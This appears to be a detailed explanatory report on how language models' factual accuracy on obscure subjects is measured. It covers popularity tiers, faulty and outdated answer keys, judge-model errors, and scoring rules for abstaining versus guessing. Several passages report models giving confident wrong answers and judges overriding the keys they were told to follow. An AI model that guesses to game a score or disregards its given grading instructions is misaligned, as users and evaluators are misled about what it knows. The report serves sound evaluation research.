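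Grading methods differ as well. *When Not to Trust Language Models* (2022), which introduced the PopQA question set, counts a reply as right if the reference answer appears anywhere in it. A model that listed several cities would pass if one of them was correct. Sun and colleagues instead gave ChatGPT the reference answer and used it to grade each reply. Its grades matched those of human graders on 98% of 840 replies.

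Language models are bad at writing questions about obscure subjects because they can only ask about facts they can already produce. When Li had GPT-5 write questions at specified levels of obscurity, about 82% ended up in the two easiest of seven tiers, regardless of the level requested. Most of Li's harder questions came from Wikidata and computer science publication records.

Databases also have gaps. Graciotti and colleagues had students mark the names of people, places and other things in nineteenth-century music journals and look them up in Wikidata. The students found no entry for 30% of the names in the English journals and 28% in the Italian ones. In the English journals, 55% of the women had no entry, compared with 27% of the men. A benchmark that samples from Wikidata cannot include the subjects missing from it.

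### The first graded results

PopQA has about 14,000 questions covering 16 relations, such as a person's occupation or a film's director. It measures popularity by the subject's monthly Wikipedia page views. The researchers gave separate results for the 4,000 least popular questions:

| Model | All questions | 4,000 least popular | Remaining questions (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Neo 20B | 25% | 16% | about 29% |
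| GPT-3 (davinci-003) | 35% | 19% | about 41% |

GPT-3 was about 12 points more accurate than GPT-Neo on the more popular questions, but only 3 points more accurate on the least popular. The researchers concluded that larger models mainly learn more about popular subjects. Much larger models have since improved on obscure subjects too.

*Head-to-Tail* followed in 2023 with 18,171 questions about films, books, academic publications and general topics. It divides the subjects of its questions into head, torso and tail groups, from most to least popular, with each group accounting for a third of the total popularity. Sun and colleagues measured popularity by votes or views where they had them, and otherwise by the number of facts or works on record. They told the models to reply "unsure" when not confident.

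| Model and response | Head | Torso | Tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, right | 40.3% | 33.4% | 19.0% |
| GPT-4, wrong | 23.3% | 19.7% | 15.9% |
| GPT-4, unsure or empty | 36.4% | 46.9% | 65.1% |
| Llama 2 70B, right | 16.2% | 13.2% | 6.1% |
| Llama 2 70B, wrong | 30.3% | 33.0% | 38.6% |
| Llama 2 70B, unsure or empty | 53.5% | 53.8% | 55.3% |

GPT-4's accuracy was half as high on obscure topics as on well-known ones, but it also gave fewer wrong answers on obscure topics because it abstained much more often. When it did answer, it was right 63% of the time on well-known topics and 54% on obscure ones. Llama abstained about equally often however well known the topic was. Its answers were right 35% of the time on well-known topics and only 14% on obscure ones, so it gave more false answers there.

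Subjects in the head are popular relative to others of their kind, so tiers from different fields can't be treated as equally obscure. GPT-4 answered 59.3% of the head questions about films correctly but only 15.8% of those about academic publications, perhaps because even a leading journal attracts far less attention than a leading film. On books, it did slightly better in the torso (24.3%) than in the head (22.8%). Even on the most popular tenth of all head questions, it answered only 46.0% correctly.

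### Scores for newer models

In *KARLA* (June 2026), Crespin, Suchanek and Holzenberger report closed-book scores for small Qwen3 models on the long-tail part of PopQA, after replacing ambiguous names with full Wikipedia titles. The models had not been trained to act as assistants.

| Parameters | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 16.4% |
| 1.7 billion | 22.3% |
| 4 billion | 23.4% |
| 8 billion | 27.3% |

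The 8-billion-parameter model scored higher than GPT-3 had on PopQA's least popular questions, although the clearer names may explain some of the difference. Making the model 13 times larger raised accuracy by 11 percentage points, but the larger model still answered nearly three-quarters of the questions incorrectly or not at all.

*Beyond Questions* reports the precision and recall of two larger models, GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V3.2, on 200 subjects in each of three popularity groups.

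| Wikidata statements about the subject | Share of all subjects | GPT-5.4 precision | GPT-5.4 recall | DeepSeek precision | DeepSeek recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 20 | 62% | 75.7% | 24.2% | 51.2% | 26.4% |
| 20 to 49 | 33% | 74.5% | 28.5% | 51.0% | 27.7% |
| 50 or more | 5% | 79.2% | 38.7% | 63.0% | 36.2% |

GPT-5.4's statements about obscure subjects were almost as accurate as its statements about popular ones, but they included far fewer of the expected facts. One likely reason is that a model can leave out what it doesn't know when nobody has asked for a particular fact. The census question requires a particular number, so a precision of 76% does not mean that GPT-5.4 would get 76% of small towns' populations right. The least popular group also contains 62% of the subjects, so most subjects in that group may be better documented than the town in the census question.

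Tests that ask for specific facts still show a large difference in recent models' accuracy between well-known and obscure topics, often more than 25 percentage points in the recall tests by Calderon and colleagues.

### What else changes as subjects become obscure?

A difference between tiers measures the effect of popularity only if the questions are otherwise alike. In this invented example, a model knows famous and obscure subjects equally well, but one tier contains more of the easier questions:

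| | Accuracy in both tiers | Share of head questions | Share of tail questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which country is it in? | 80% | 70% | 30% |
| Who directed it? | 20% | 30% | 70% |

The model scores 62% in the head and 38% in the tail. The whole 24-point gap comes from the mix of relations.

Accuracy on PopQA differed between relations. Models did well on questions about a subject's country, whether or not the subject was popular. On questions about directors, accuracy was low overall and rose clearly with popularity. The researchers suggest that models often guess a country from the subject's name. When a relation had few possible answers, models also tended to give the most common one, such as "red" for a colour.

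Yuan, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Holistic Evaluation of LLMs on Factual Knowledge Recall*, tested a much wider range of relations. Their benchmark, FACT-BENCH, has 20,000 questions in 20 subject areas and covers 134 relations, including 22 whose answers are dates and 22 whose answers are numbers. Half the questions in each area come from the most popular quarter of facts and half from the least popular quarter, measured by Wikipedia page views in 2021. To make sure models had a chance to learn the answers, the researchers kept only facts whose answer also appeared in the subject's Wikipedia article.

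GPT-4, the best of the 31 models tested, gave the exact answer to 65.9% of the questions after seeing ten worked examples. Popularity and relation type strongly predicted whether models were right, while subject area mattered much less. Models did worse on dates and numbers than on names. A model's score on obscure topics from a benchmark that mostly asks for names therefore probably overstates its accuracy on census figures.

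Sun and colleagues wrote the same number of head, torso and tail questions from each template in *Head-to-Tail*, so that each tier has the same mix of relations. The answers can still be easier to guess in one tier than in another, which an evaluator can check by scoring the most common answer to each template separately in every tier.

The wording of a question can also favour famous subjects. *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (2026) tested questions that used different names for the same subject. The accuracy of Pythia-12B, an open model with public training data, rose with how often the subject appeared in that data and with how often the name used in the question did. Obscure subjects are also more likely to share a name. Braslavski and colleagues counted 3,293 river names that needed a further detail, such as the country, to identify a single river, and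 found eight Colorado Rivers on English Wikipedia. A model asked about "the Colorado River" will probably describe the most famous one.

Accuracy also depends on the direction of a question. Calderon and colleagues found that a model may correctly answer that Oasis played its first concert at the Boardwalk club but fail to name the band when asked who played their first concert there. Models did no worse on reversed questions than on direct ones when they could pick the answer from a list. A benchmark that asked direct questions about famous subjects and reversed ones about obscure subjects would exaggerate the effect of popularity.

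### The same question about two subjects

Zong, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *COMPARISONQA*, control for differences between questions by asking the same question about a popular subject and an obscure one of the same type. One pair consists of two racers, Alexis Vuillermoz, who has 238 recorded relationships in the database DBpedia, and Jamie Stauffer, who has 66. The question is what type of racing each mainly takes part in. The four options are also the same, but the right answer is road cycling for Vuillermoz and motorcycle racing for Stauffer.

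GPT-4o-mini wrote all 283,455 shared questions from short descriptions of the subjects. Three postgraduate students checked 200 pairs and judged 95.5% of them correct and well written for both subjects.

| Model | Popular subject | Obscure subject | Difference (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, no examples | 93.9% | 85.8% | 8.1 |
| GPT-4o-mini, no examples | 85.6% | 73.9% | 11.8 |
| Llama 3 8B, with examples | 75.6% | 61.0% | 14.6 |

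All 16 models did worse on the obscure subjects, so the difference between tiers is not just a result of asking harder questions about them. It looks smaller here than on PopQA or *Head-to-Tail* partly because a model that knows nothing can guess one in four answers. If a model knows a share k of the answers and guesses the rest at random, its accuracy is

k + (1 − k)/4

By this formula, Llama's accuracy was 67% on popular subjects and 48% on obscure ones, a difference of 19 points instead of 14.6. Zong and colleagues dealt with guessing differently, counting an answer only if the model's confidence in it was also fairly high when no other options were shown. Llama's scores fell to 65.1% and 43.7%, a difference of 21.5 points.

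Paired questions can still differ in ways other than how well known their subjects are. *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026) found that models tend to choose well-known answers to multiple-choice questions. Correcting for this raised the accuracy of a small model, DeepSeek-V2-Lite, from 41.7% to 54.0% on questions from Natural Questions. In *ComparisonQA*, the right answer for the popular subject is also an option for the obscure one. If that answer is usually better known than the other options, this preference would help a model on the popular subject and hurt it on the obscure one, even if the model had learned nothing about either. Zong and colleagues' check on certainty may catch some of these guesses, but it wasn't designed to measure this preference.

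Two sets of equally obscure subjects can also differ greatly in difficulty. Graciotti and colleagues asked models to match names in a text to their Wikidata entries. One set of names came from the music journals, and another with a similar spread of popularity came from web documents. On the least popular tenth of names, Llama 3.3 70B had an F1 score of 0.70 for the web documents and zero for the journals. The journals contain old-fashioned language and scanning errors, while the web documents are closer to what models see in training.

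The same team also wrote questions about people and things in the journals, all answerable from Wikipedia. Llama 3.3 70B answered 32% of the English questions and 31% of the Italian ones fully correctly, and GPT-4o mini answered 21% and 20%. Of the 14 English questions that every model got wrong, eight depended on a point in time, such as where the composer François-Joseph Fétis taught in 1821. The census question also depends on a point in time, since a town's population changes between censuses.

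### Long answers about rivers, disasters and cars

Braslavski and colleagues built the RiDiC dataset to test how well a model describes obscure subjects in its own words, which short questions don't measure. The dataset covers 1,000 rivers, 1,000 natural disasters and 1,000 car models. As in *Head-to-Tail*, each tier accounts for a third of the total popularity, measured in RiDiC by English Wikipedia page views in 2024. Most of the subjects are in the tail, but the researchers excluded subjects with very short or unfinished pages because they needed evidence to check the answers.

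GPT-5 and two smaller models wrote about each subject in English, and also in Chinese if it had a Chinese Wikipedia page. A version of FActScore then split each text into about 20 to 30 claims and checked them against the subject's Wikipedia page. The table gives the share of GPT-5's claims that the checker found supported, followed by the difference between head and tail subjects. The last column shows that difference when the checker could also use other Wikipedia pages found by search.

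| Texts by GPT-5 | Head | Torso | Tail | Difference (points) | Difference with search results (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rivers, English | 74% | 63% | 50% | 24 | 13 |
| Disasters, English | 88% | 85% | 63% | 25 | 14 |
| Cars, English | 77% | 72% | 63% | 14 | 8 |
| Rivers, Chinese | 50% | 39% | 35% | 15 | 22 |
| Disasters, Chinese | 45% | 47% | 39% | 6 | 31 |
| Cars, Chinese | 45% | 41% | 40% | 5 | 11 |

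Scores generally fell from well-known (head) to obscure (tail) topics, but the size of the fall depended heavily on the evidence used to check the texts. For the same texts, using search results as evidence nearly halved the difference in English but widened it in Chinese. The researchers suspect that the search returned irrelevant passages, especially in Chinese. The head scores for disasters are also uncertain because that tier contains only 20 events.

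The Chinese tiers are less meaningful because they are also based on English page views. English and Chinese views of disaster pages are almost unrelated, which may help explain why scores for disasters barely differed between tiers before the researchers added search results. The checker probably also makes Chinese texts look less accurate than they are. When Braslavski and colleagues translated the original FActScore claims and evidence into Chinese, the automatic score was 53.9%, compared with 61.7% from human annotators. GPT-5's overall English and Chinese scores differed by 17 to 26 points, more than twice that 7.8-point gap. Thin coverage on Chinese Wikipedia could account for some of the remaining difference.

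River lengths allow a more direct test, because the researchers could compare each figure with Wikidata instead of relying on a judge. These are the average errors, as a percentage of the recorded length:

| Model | Head | Torso | Tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 10.1% | 3.8% | 16.9% |
| Llama 3 8B | 6.6% | 10.5% | 63.4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 2.5% | 21.5% | 80.2% |

GPT-5's figures for obscure rivers were much more accurate than the small models'. However, the researchers found lengths to compare in its texts for only 420 tail rivers, against 496 for Llama and 507 for Qwen, so it may have left out lengths for some of the harder ones. Its average error was higher for head rivers than for torso rivers, but with only 76 head rivers, a few large errors could explain that. An error of 17% would still be too large for many uses. For the town's population of 3,862, it would be about 650 people.

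### Which average answers which question?

An overall score combines the tiers, and its value depends on how much weight each one gets. Suppose a model's accuracy is 95% in the head, 75% in the torso and 40% in the tail:

| Weights for head, torso and tail | Average accuracy | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 70% | How accurate is the model if every tier matters equally? |
| 70%, 20%, 10% | 85.5% | How often will users get a right answer if their questions follow this pattern? |
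| 0.01%, 0.05%, 99.94% | 40.0% | How often is the model right about a subject picked at random from the database? |

The second average is 0.70 × 95 + 0.20 × 75 + 0.10 × 40. The weights in the third row are the shares of film titles in each tier of *Head-to-Tail*.

Equal weights can also approximate the accuracy users experience if each tier holds a third of the total popularity, as in *Head-to-Tail* and RiDiC. This works only if people ask a chatbot about subjects in proportion to their votes or page views, and if the sample from each tier reflects its popular subjects as well as its more numerous obscure ones. Sun and colleagues note that the developers of major chatbots do not publish what users ask, so outside evaluators can rarely check the first condition.

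Published overall scores often depend on how many well-known and obscure subjects the researchers sampled. In RiDiC, 89% of the disasters are in the tail, the most obscure tier, compared with 70% of the cars. GPT-5 scored 66% on disasters and 67% on cars overall, but it did at least as well on disasters as on cars in every tier. Its overall score on disasters is lower only because a larger share of them are obscure. When each tier counts equally, it scores about 79% on disasters and 71% on cars.

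An average weighted by use can also hide a problem with obscure subjects. If the model's tail accuracy fell from 40% to 10%, an average weighted for users who ask mostly about famous subjects would drop only from 85.5% to 82.5%, while the equal-weight average would drop from 70% to 60%. Reporting each tier's accuracy alongside the average lets readers see the drop and apply their own weights.

An archive that wants to offer the model to its readers could base the weights on its own record of enquiries. If 5% of those enquiries concerned head subjects, 15% torso subjects and 80% tail subjects, the model that scored 85.5% for the general public would be right 48% of the time for the archive's readers.

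## How reliable are answer keys for obscure topics?

The graded benchmarks treat their stored answers as correct, but some of those answers are wrong or incomplete. A key for the census question could fail in four ways:

| Problem | Example |
|---|---|
| The name is ambiguous | Two towns share the name, and the key has the population of the other one |
| The source is wrong or out of date | A database has 3,682 because someone mistyped 3,862 |
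| Credible sources disagree | The printed volume has 3,862, and a later official revision has 3,871 |
| The grader misapplies the key | The reply and the key both have 3,862, but the judge rejects the reply for adding a detail that the key lacks |

### Questions that fit several subjects

Many questions about obscure subjects are ambiguous because more than one subject has the same name. *LongTailQA* (Xion, Hadler and colleagues, 2026) examined PopQA, which turns Wikidata facts into questions, and two similar sets, WITQA and EntityQA. It found that 8–30% of the long-tail questions refer to subjects whose names are not unique. A model that correctly answers such a question about one subject gets no credit if the key is about another.

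Xion and colleagues used Wikipedia's links and entries to make the questions specific, which improved accuracy by "up to 24.7%". It is unclear from the abstract whether this means percentage points or a relative gain. Starting from 20% accuracy, the first would give 44.7% and the second about 25%. If at most 30% of the questions were ambiguous, a gain of 24.7 points over a whole set would mean that more than four-fifths of those ambiguous questions went from wrong to right. A relative gain seems more likely, unless the researchers measured accuracy on the ambiguous questions alone. Systems that retrieve documents before answering gained significantly more than models answering from memory, probably because a search for a shared name can return pages about the wrong subject.

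Someone writing an answer key from a database may not notice that two subjects share a name. *Evaluating Entity Disambiguation and the Role of Popularity in Retrieval-Based NLP* (2021) grouped Wikidata entries that have the same name. On average, each group had about three subjects, but only two of those subjects had recorded facts that the researchers could use. If two towns share a name and Wikidata records the population of only one, a question about the town's population looks unambiguous in the database, even though Wikipedia may give figures for both.

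When several subjects share a name, an evaluator can add a detail to the question, such as the county, or accept an answer for each subject. *DeepAmbigQA* (2025) takes the second approach in half of its 3,600 questions and works out the answers for each subject separately.

Ambiguity may be more common than wrong keys. In a 2020 question-answering competition, people reviewed answers that did not match the key. *NeurIPS 2020 EfficientQA Competition* (2021) analyses samples of 50 questions for which the reviewers had accepted such an answer. An ambiguous reference explained 20% of the cases, and a wrong key explained 2–6%.

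### What was wrong with SimpleQA's labels?

SimpleQA, which OpenAI released in 2024, has 4,326 short questions, mostly about obscure facts. According to *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024), one person wrote each question and answer, and a second person answered the question independently. The researchers kept the question only if the two answers matched and the sources came from at least two websites.

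A third person then answered 1,000 of the questions, and 56 of those answers did not match the key according to an automatic grader. The researchers traced the mismatches by hand:

| Cause of the mismatch | Answers |
|---|---|
| The grader rejected a right answer | 15 |
| The third person gave an incomplete answer | 7 |
| The third person contradicted their own source | 6 |
| The question or key had a real fault | 28 |

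Wei and colleagues estimate that about 3% of the benchmark is faulty. Some questions were ambiguous, such as one that asked for the distance between two cities without specifying by road or by air. Others had more than one right answer. John Lennon's psychedelic Rolls-Royce, for instance, appeared at the same exhibition in both 2014 and 2015. The estimate may be too low, because three people who all find the same mistaken web page will agree on the wrong answer. Wikipedia was a source for about 3,500 of the questions.

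In *SimpleQA Verified*, Google researchers (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) found more problems in SimpleQA, including wrong answers, dates that were too precise or not precise enough for the question, and source links that were dead or irrelevant. The set was also repetitive, with 119 questions about when Colombian municipalities were founded. The researchers removed near-duplicates and balanced the topics, which left 1,218 questions, then compared the key with the listed sources and with answers from models that could search the web. The final set has 1,000 questions.

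| Step | Questions left | Gemini 2.5 Pro's score |
|---|---|---|
| Before comparing sources | 1,218 | 54.0% |
| Correct or remove non-numerical questions with conflicting sources | 1,117 | 56.1% |
| Remove numerical questions whose sources differ by more than 5% | 1,073 | 56.5% |
| Accept a range of values for numerical answers | 1,073 | 58.4% |

The score combines accuracy over all questions with accuracy over those the model attempted. The last step raised the score by almost two points without removing any questions. The original grader required every significant figure to match, so it rejected 8,333 as the number of United Nations volunteers when the key had 8,282. The new key allows a margin of about 1% for most quantities from 51 to 10,000. For the town of 3,862 people, it would accept any figure from 3,824 to 3,900.

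Haas and colleagues removed 145 of the 1,218 questions, or 12%, because of conflicting sources or ambiguity. That is four times Wei and colleagues' estimate, but the two figures aren't comparable. Sources can conflict even when the key is right, and Haas and colleagues had already favoured questions that three leading models got wrong. Choosing hard questions also raises the share of wrong keys. Suppose 30 of 1,000 keys are wrong, and all three models are marked wrong on those questions. If all three also fail 388 of the other 970, keeping only the questions that all three failed leaves 30 wrong keys among 418, which raises the error rate from 3% to 7%.

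Errors can also spread from one benchmark to another. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) used a statistical method from educational testing to flag suspicious questions, which the researchers then read. They found that newer benchmarks had inherited mistakes from older ones, sometimes in many generated variants of the same question. The reference answers that judges use can also contain errors, and 15 of those in MT-Bench were wrong or inconsistent.

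### Keys that go out of date

In *When Benchmarks Age*, Jiang, Chang and colleagues (2025) searched for current answers to the time-sensitive questions in five older benchmarks. By July 2025, the key was out of date for 24% of these questions in Natural Questions and 64% in BoolQ. One key still named China, not India, as the most populous country. Depending on the model and the benchmark, the model gave an up-to-date answer that contradicted the key on 8–24% of the time-sensitive questions.

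These figures are approximate because the search process was right only about 90% of the time when people checked it. GPT-4o-mini had the highest rate of up-to-date answers that contradicted the key, but that rate may be inflated because the same model extracted the current answers from the search results.

The answer to a census question doesn't go out of date if the question names the year. The closed-book test in *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) likewise accepts only facts that don't change or that the question ties to a date. Wikipedia must also support every answer, which excludes population questions about towns whose figures appear only in a printed volume.

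### What if credible sources disagree?

Benchmark designers often remove questions on which sources disagree. ElephantBench, the August 2026 benchmark from *Blind Men and the Elephant*, consists entirely of such questions. The researchers started with web pages that a standard quality filter would remove from training data, and used language models to find pages that contradicted each other about a fact. They kept a question only if human reviewers approved it and an independent authoritative source supported each answer. This left 1,094 of the 8,254 candidate questions.

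The researchers tested 32 models without search. The best, Kimi K3, gave both documented answers to 52.4% of the questions and only one of them to 45.3%. It failed on the other 2.4%, where it gave neither answer or added a wrong one. On average, the models gave both answers to 38.7% of the questions about people, organisations and events, but to only 12.0% of those about government and civic affairs, the category probably closer to the census question.

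The same replies would score very differently against an ordinary key with one answer per question. If the key contained one of the two documented answers, picked at random, Kimi K3 would match it on about half of the questions to which it gave a single answer, or 22.6% of all questions. The model would score 75% if the grader also accepted replies that gave both answers, and 23% if the grader rejected them for not choosing, as SimpleQA Verified's grading rules require. In practice, single answers would probably lose fewer points, because models tended to give the answer that more pages supported, and someone writing a key would probably find that answer first too.

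Giving both answers isn't always more accurate. In one ElephantBench question, sources disagree on whether Mother Teresa was born on 26 or 27 August 1910. Only one date can be right, but a model gets full credit for giving both and only partial credit for giving just the correct one. ElephantBench therefore measures knowledge of published claims, which is useful when nobody can determine the right answer. For the town, an evaluator who can see the original returns should use them to correct the key instead of accepting every published figure.

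### Right keys, wrong grades

A short key covers only part of a longer reply. If a model writes that a town had 3,862 inhabitants, down from a decade earlier, a key that gives only the population can be used to check the number but not the decline. Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026) studied how graders treat such additions in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*. They collected 900 answers from three small models to questions from TriviaQA, HotpotQA and TruthfulQA. A person who could consult outside sources labelled an answer a hallucination only if it contradicted the key or contained a specific false claim.

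Seven judge models then labelled the same answers under different instructions. One prompt used a faithfulness standard, under which anything the key doesn't support counts as a hallucination. Another told the judge to look for contradictions and false claims instead. These are the combined results for three of the judges:

| Judge | Right answers labelled hallucinations, faithfulness prompt | Same, factual prompt | Hallucinations missed, faithfulness prompt | Same, factual prompt |
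|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 76% | 15% | 1% | 12% |
| GPT-5-mini | 51% | 12% | 4% | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 17% | 11% | 11% | 14% |

Under the faithfulness prompt, GPT-5.4 rejected three-quarters of the correct answers. In a separate test, removing extra details from answers cut the rate of such mistakes from 52.9% to 23.2%, which suggests that the details caused many of them. The factual prompt worked much better overall, but judges using it missed more false claims. The answer key doesn't cover the extra details, so a judge would probably miss even more false claims on obscure subjects. An evaluator can avoid the problem by asking the model for only the number, or by grading only the part of the reply that answers the question.

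The October 2026 study also affects how far to trust published tests of error detectors. Many tests label answers by comparing them with short keys, some by just counting shared words. Valjakka and colleagues point out that the original tests of semantic entropy on sentence-length answers used GPT-4 to decide whether each answer meant the same as the expected one, without separately checking whether it was true. A detector's AUC may therefore partly reflect how well it predicts agreement with the key.

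Judges also sometimes ignore the key when they believe something else. In January 2026, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, tested this by replacing right answers in the key with wrong ones. (They are not the team that studied how to correct for judges' errors.) They told 13 judges to grade replies by the key they were given. Half the replies matched the key and half did not, so guessing would score 50%. In these results, the replacement was a random answer of the same type, such as another person's name:

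| Judge | PopQA, original key | PopQA, replaced key | SciQ (science questions), original key | SciQ, replaced key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98.0% | 70.9% | 98.5% | 49.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 99.2% | 85.7% | 96.0% | 36.2% |
| Qwen3-30B | 99.5% | 86.5% | 98.6% | 49.3% |
| Qwen3-30B with reasoning | 99.7% | 97.8% | 99.0% | 85.2% |
| GPT-5 | 99.7% | 99.3% | 97.6% | 95.3% |

The judges made most of their mistakes by rejecting replies that matched the replacement key. They made almost no additional mistakes when the replacement matched the answer they would have given anyway, so the mistakes did not come from misreading the task. Telling GPT-4o more firmly to follow the key reduced its drop on PopQA from 27.1 to 18.5 points. Asking it to reason first helped on PopQA but worsened its results on SciQ. GPT-5 was barely affected, so the problem may be largely solved in current judges.

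Older judges overrode the key more often when the replacement was a famous person than when it was an obscure one. They also overrode it more often when the fact never changes. A judge is therefore more likely to follow the key for a small town's population, where it does not strongly favor any answer, than for a well-known fact. For obscure subjects, the greater risk is that the judge follows a key that is wrong.

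### How much do wrong keys change a score?

If 10% of the keys are wrong and a wrong key never matches a true answer, a model that gets everything right scores 90%. In general, let e be the share of wrong keys, a the model's accuracy on questions with right keys, and b the share of wrong keys that its answers happen to match. Then

measured accuracy = (1 − e)·a + e·b

With e at 10%, b at zero, and a model that is equally accurate on both groups of questions:

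| True accuracy | Measured accuracy | Share of apparent errors that are really right answers |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 36% | 6% |
| 80% | 72% | 29% |
| 95% | 85.5% | 66% |
| 100% | 90% | 100% |

The key is equally inaccurate in every row, but its faults account for a larger share of the apparent errors as the model improves. For the weakest model, nearly all the apparent errors are real. For the model with 95% accuracy, two-thirds are faults in the key, so an evaluator who studied that model's apparent errors would mostly learn about the benchmark.

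For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026), physicists reviewed questions from six benchmarks. In three sets drawn from public sources, they examined 152 questions that GPT-5.6-Sol seemed to get wrong on every attempt. The model was at fault in only four. In the other 148, the question or key was faulty, or the grader had rejected a correct answer, for example because it wrote the same formula differently. Correcting the evaluation raised the model's score on the physics questions in Humanity's Last Exam from 47.3% to 78.7%, although the second figure covers only the 116 of 202 questions that the researchers kept.

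Models still make many real errors on obscure facts, so wrong answer keys probably explain a smaller share of their apparent errors there than elsewhere. But the keys are harder to correct. A physicist can often work out the right answer from the problem itself, while correcting a town's population requires finding a record of it.

Wrong keys can also create or hide a difference in accuracy between well-known and obscure subjects. Suppose a model is 80% accurate on both, but 2% of the keys for well-known subjects and 15% of the keys for obscure ones are wrong. If the wrong keys never match its answers, it scores 78.4% on well-known subjects and 68% on obscure ones, a gap of more than 10 points caused entirely by the keys. Keys for obscure subjects may well be worse, since fewer people read and correct the sources, but SimpleQA's estimated 3% error rate covers all its questions together, so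 it can't confirm this.

Errors in an answer key inflate a model's score if the model learned the same errors. Suppose 15% of the answers in a key for obscure topics are errors copied from web pages, and the model repeats all of them. If it gets half of the remaining questions right, its true accuracy is 42.5% but it scores 57.5%. Such a model could outrank a more accurate one. With 10% of the key wrong, a model that answered every question correctly would score 90%, while one that repeated all the key's errors and got everything else right would score 100%.

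An evaluator who rechecks only the answers marked wrong will miss faulty keys that the model's answers matched. Ansari and colleagues selected questions this way for four of their six benchmarks, so that part of their review could find only faults that had lowered the model's score. To estimate how much faulty keys distort a comparison between tiers, an evaluator has to check a random sample of keys from each tier, including those the model matched.

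## How should right answers, wrong answers and refusals be scored?

Even with a perfect answer key, an evaluator has to decide how to score "I don't know". A model that admits it doesn't know a town's population hasn't helped the user, but it hasn't misled them either. Evaluators mostly use four measures:

accuracy = right answers / all questions

accuracy among attempted answers = right answers / (all questions − abstentions)

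hallucination rate = wrong answers / (all questions − right answers)

net score = 100 × (right answers − wrong answers) / all questions

The model got 30 of 100 towns right, got 50 wrong and abstained on 20, so it was right in 37.5% of the answers it attempted. Its hallucination rate is 71% (50 of the 70 towns it didn't get right), and its net score is −20 (30 − 50).

All four measures depend on how willing a model is to guess, as well as on what it knows. Suppose a model faces 1,000 questions about towns. It has a 95% chance of being right on 200 of them, a 60% chance on 300, and a 2% chance on the other 500. The table shows its expected scores under four policies:

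| Policy | Right | Wrong | Accuracy | Accuracy among attempted answers | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer everything | 380 | 620 | 38% | 38% | 100% | −24 |
| Answer if more than 50% sure | 370 | 130 | 37% | 74% | 21% | 24 |
| Answer if more than 90% sure | 190 | 10 | 19% | 95% | 1% | 18 |
| Refuse everything | 0 | 0 | 0% | undefined | 0% | 0 |

The model has the same factual knowledge in every row. Accuracy is highest when it answers every question, although the last 500 guesses add 490 wrong answers and only 10 right ones. The hallucination rate is lowest when it refuses every question.

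In a summary of their work for OpenAI, Kalai and colleagues divide wrong answers by all questions to get a hallucination rate of 75% for o4-mini on SimpleQA. Dividing instead by only wrong answers and abstentions gives 99%, because the model almost never abstained.

Some benchmarks, including SimpleQA Verified, combine accuracy with accuracy among attempted answers in an F-score:

F = 2 × right answers / (all questions + attempted questions)

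This measure still rewards guessing. An extra answer raises a model's expected score whenever its chance of being right is more than half the model's current F-score. A model with an F-score of 60% gains from any guess that is more than 30% likely to be right, while at an F-score of 20% the threshold is 10%. Models that know little about the subject therefore have the strongest incentive to guess.

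### How sure should a model be before it answers?

Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer costs p points. If the model's answer has probability q of being right, its expected score is

q − (1 − q)·p

This is above zero, and so better than abstaining, when

q > p / (1 + p)

| Cost of a wrong answer (p) | Answer only if the chance of being right is above |
|---|---|
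| 0 | 0% |
| 1/3 | 25% |
| 1 | 50% |
| 3 | 75% |
| 9 | 90% |

The first row is ordinary accuracy, under which any guess is worth making. The net score uses a penalty of 1 for a wrong answer, so it rewards answers that are more likely right than wrong. An evaluator can also choose a minimum confidence for answering, t, and set the penalty at t/(1 − t). Kalai and colleagues propose this formula, although their paper gives the penalty for 75% as 2 instead of 3. A penalty of 2 would reward answering at any confidence above 67%.

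Even a small penalty for errors discourages wild guesses. A guess at a stranger's birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of being right, so guessing lowers the expected score once the penalty exceeds 1/364 of a point. Giving credit for abstaining has a similar effect. If errors carry no penalty but "I don't know" earns half a point, a model should again answer only when it is more than 50% sure.

### A benchmark that penalises wrong answers

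AA-Omniscience, a benchmark from the testing company Artificial Analysis, uses the net score as its main measure. It launched in November 2025 with 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science, engineering and mathematics.

Jackson and colleagues had a program built on GPT-5 write the questions from official documents and other authoritative sources. The program then revised or removed questions that were ambiguous or depended on a particular source. For example, it replaced "Which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law?" with a question about a Privy Council case decided in 2020, and it dropped a question about when the Python 3.13 documentation was last modified. They also tested the questions on models from many companies to make sure the questions were hard enough. They concede that the wording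 may favour models from the same family as GPT-5, which wrote all the questions.

The models answer without search or other tools. They are instructed to give only the answer, or to say clearly that they don't know or need more context, because this is better than a wrong answer. The instructions don't specify how much better.

A judge model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, compares each reply with the reference and labels it correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. The researchers chose this judge because it agreed with human graders more closely than three other models did. A partially correct answer counts as zero in the net score. A reply that contains a clear "I don't know" along with possible answers counts as not attempted, so a model can include a doubtful guess without risking a penalty.

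Only three of the 36 models tested at launch scored above zero. In this table, the figures marked with an asterisk are calculated from the rounded results:

| Model, November 2025 | Accuracy | Wrong answers | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | 31%* | 49%* | 4.8 |
| Grok 4 | 39% | 39%* | 64% | about 0* |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 22%* | 26% | −6* |
| GPT-5, high reasoning effort | 39% | 49%* | 81% | −10* |

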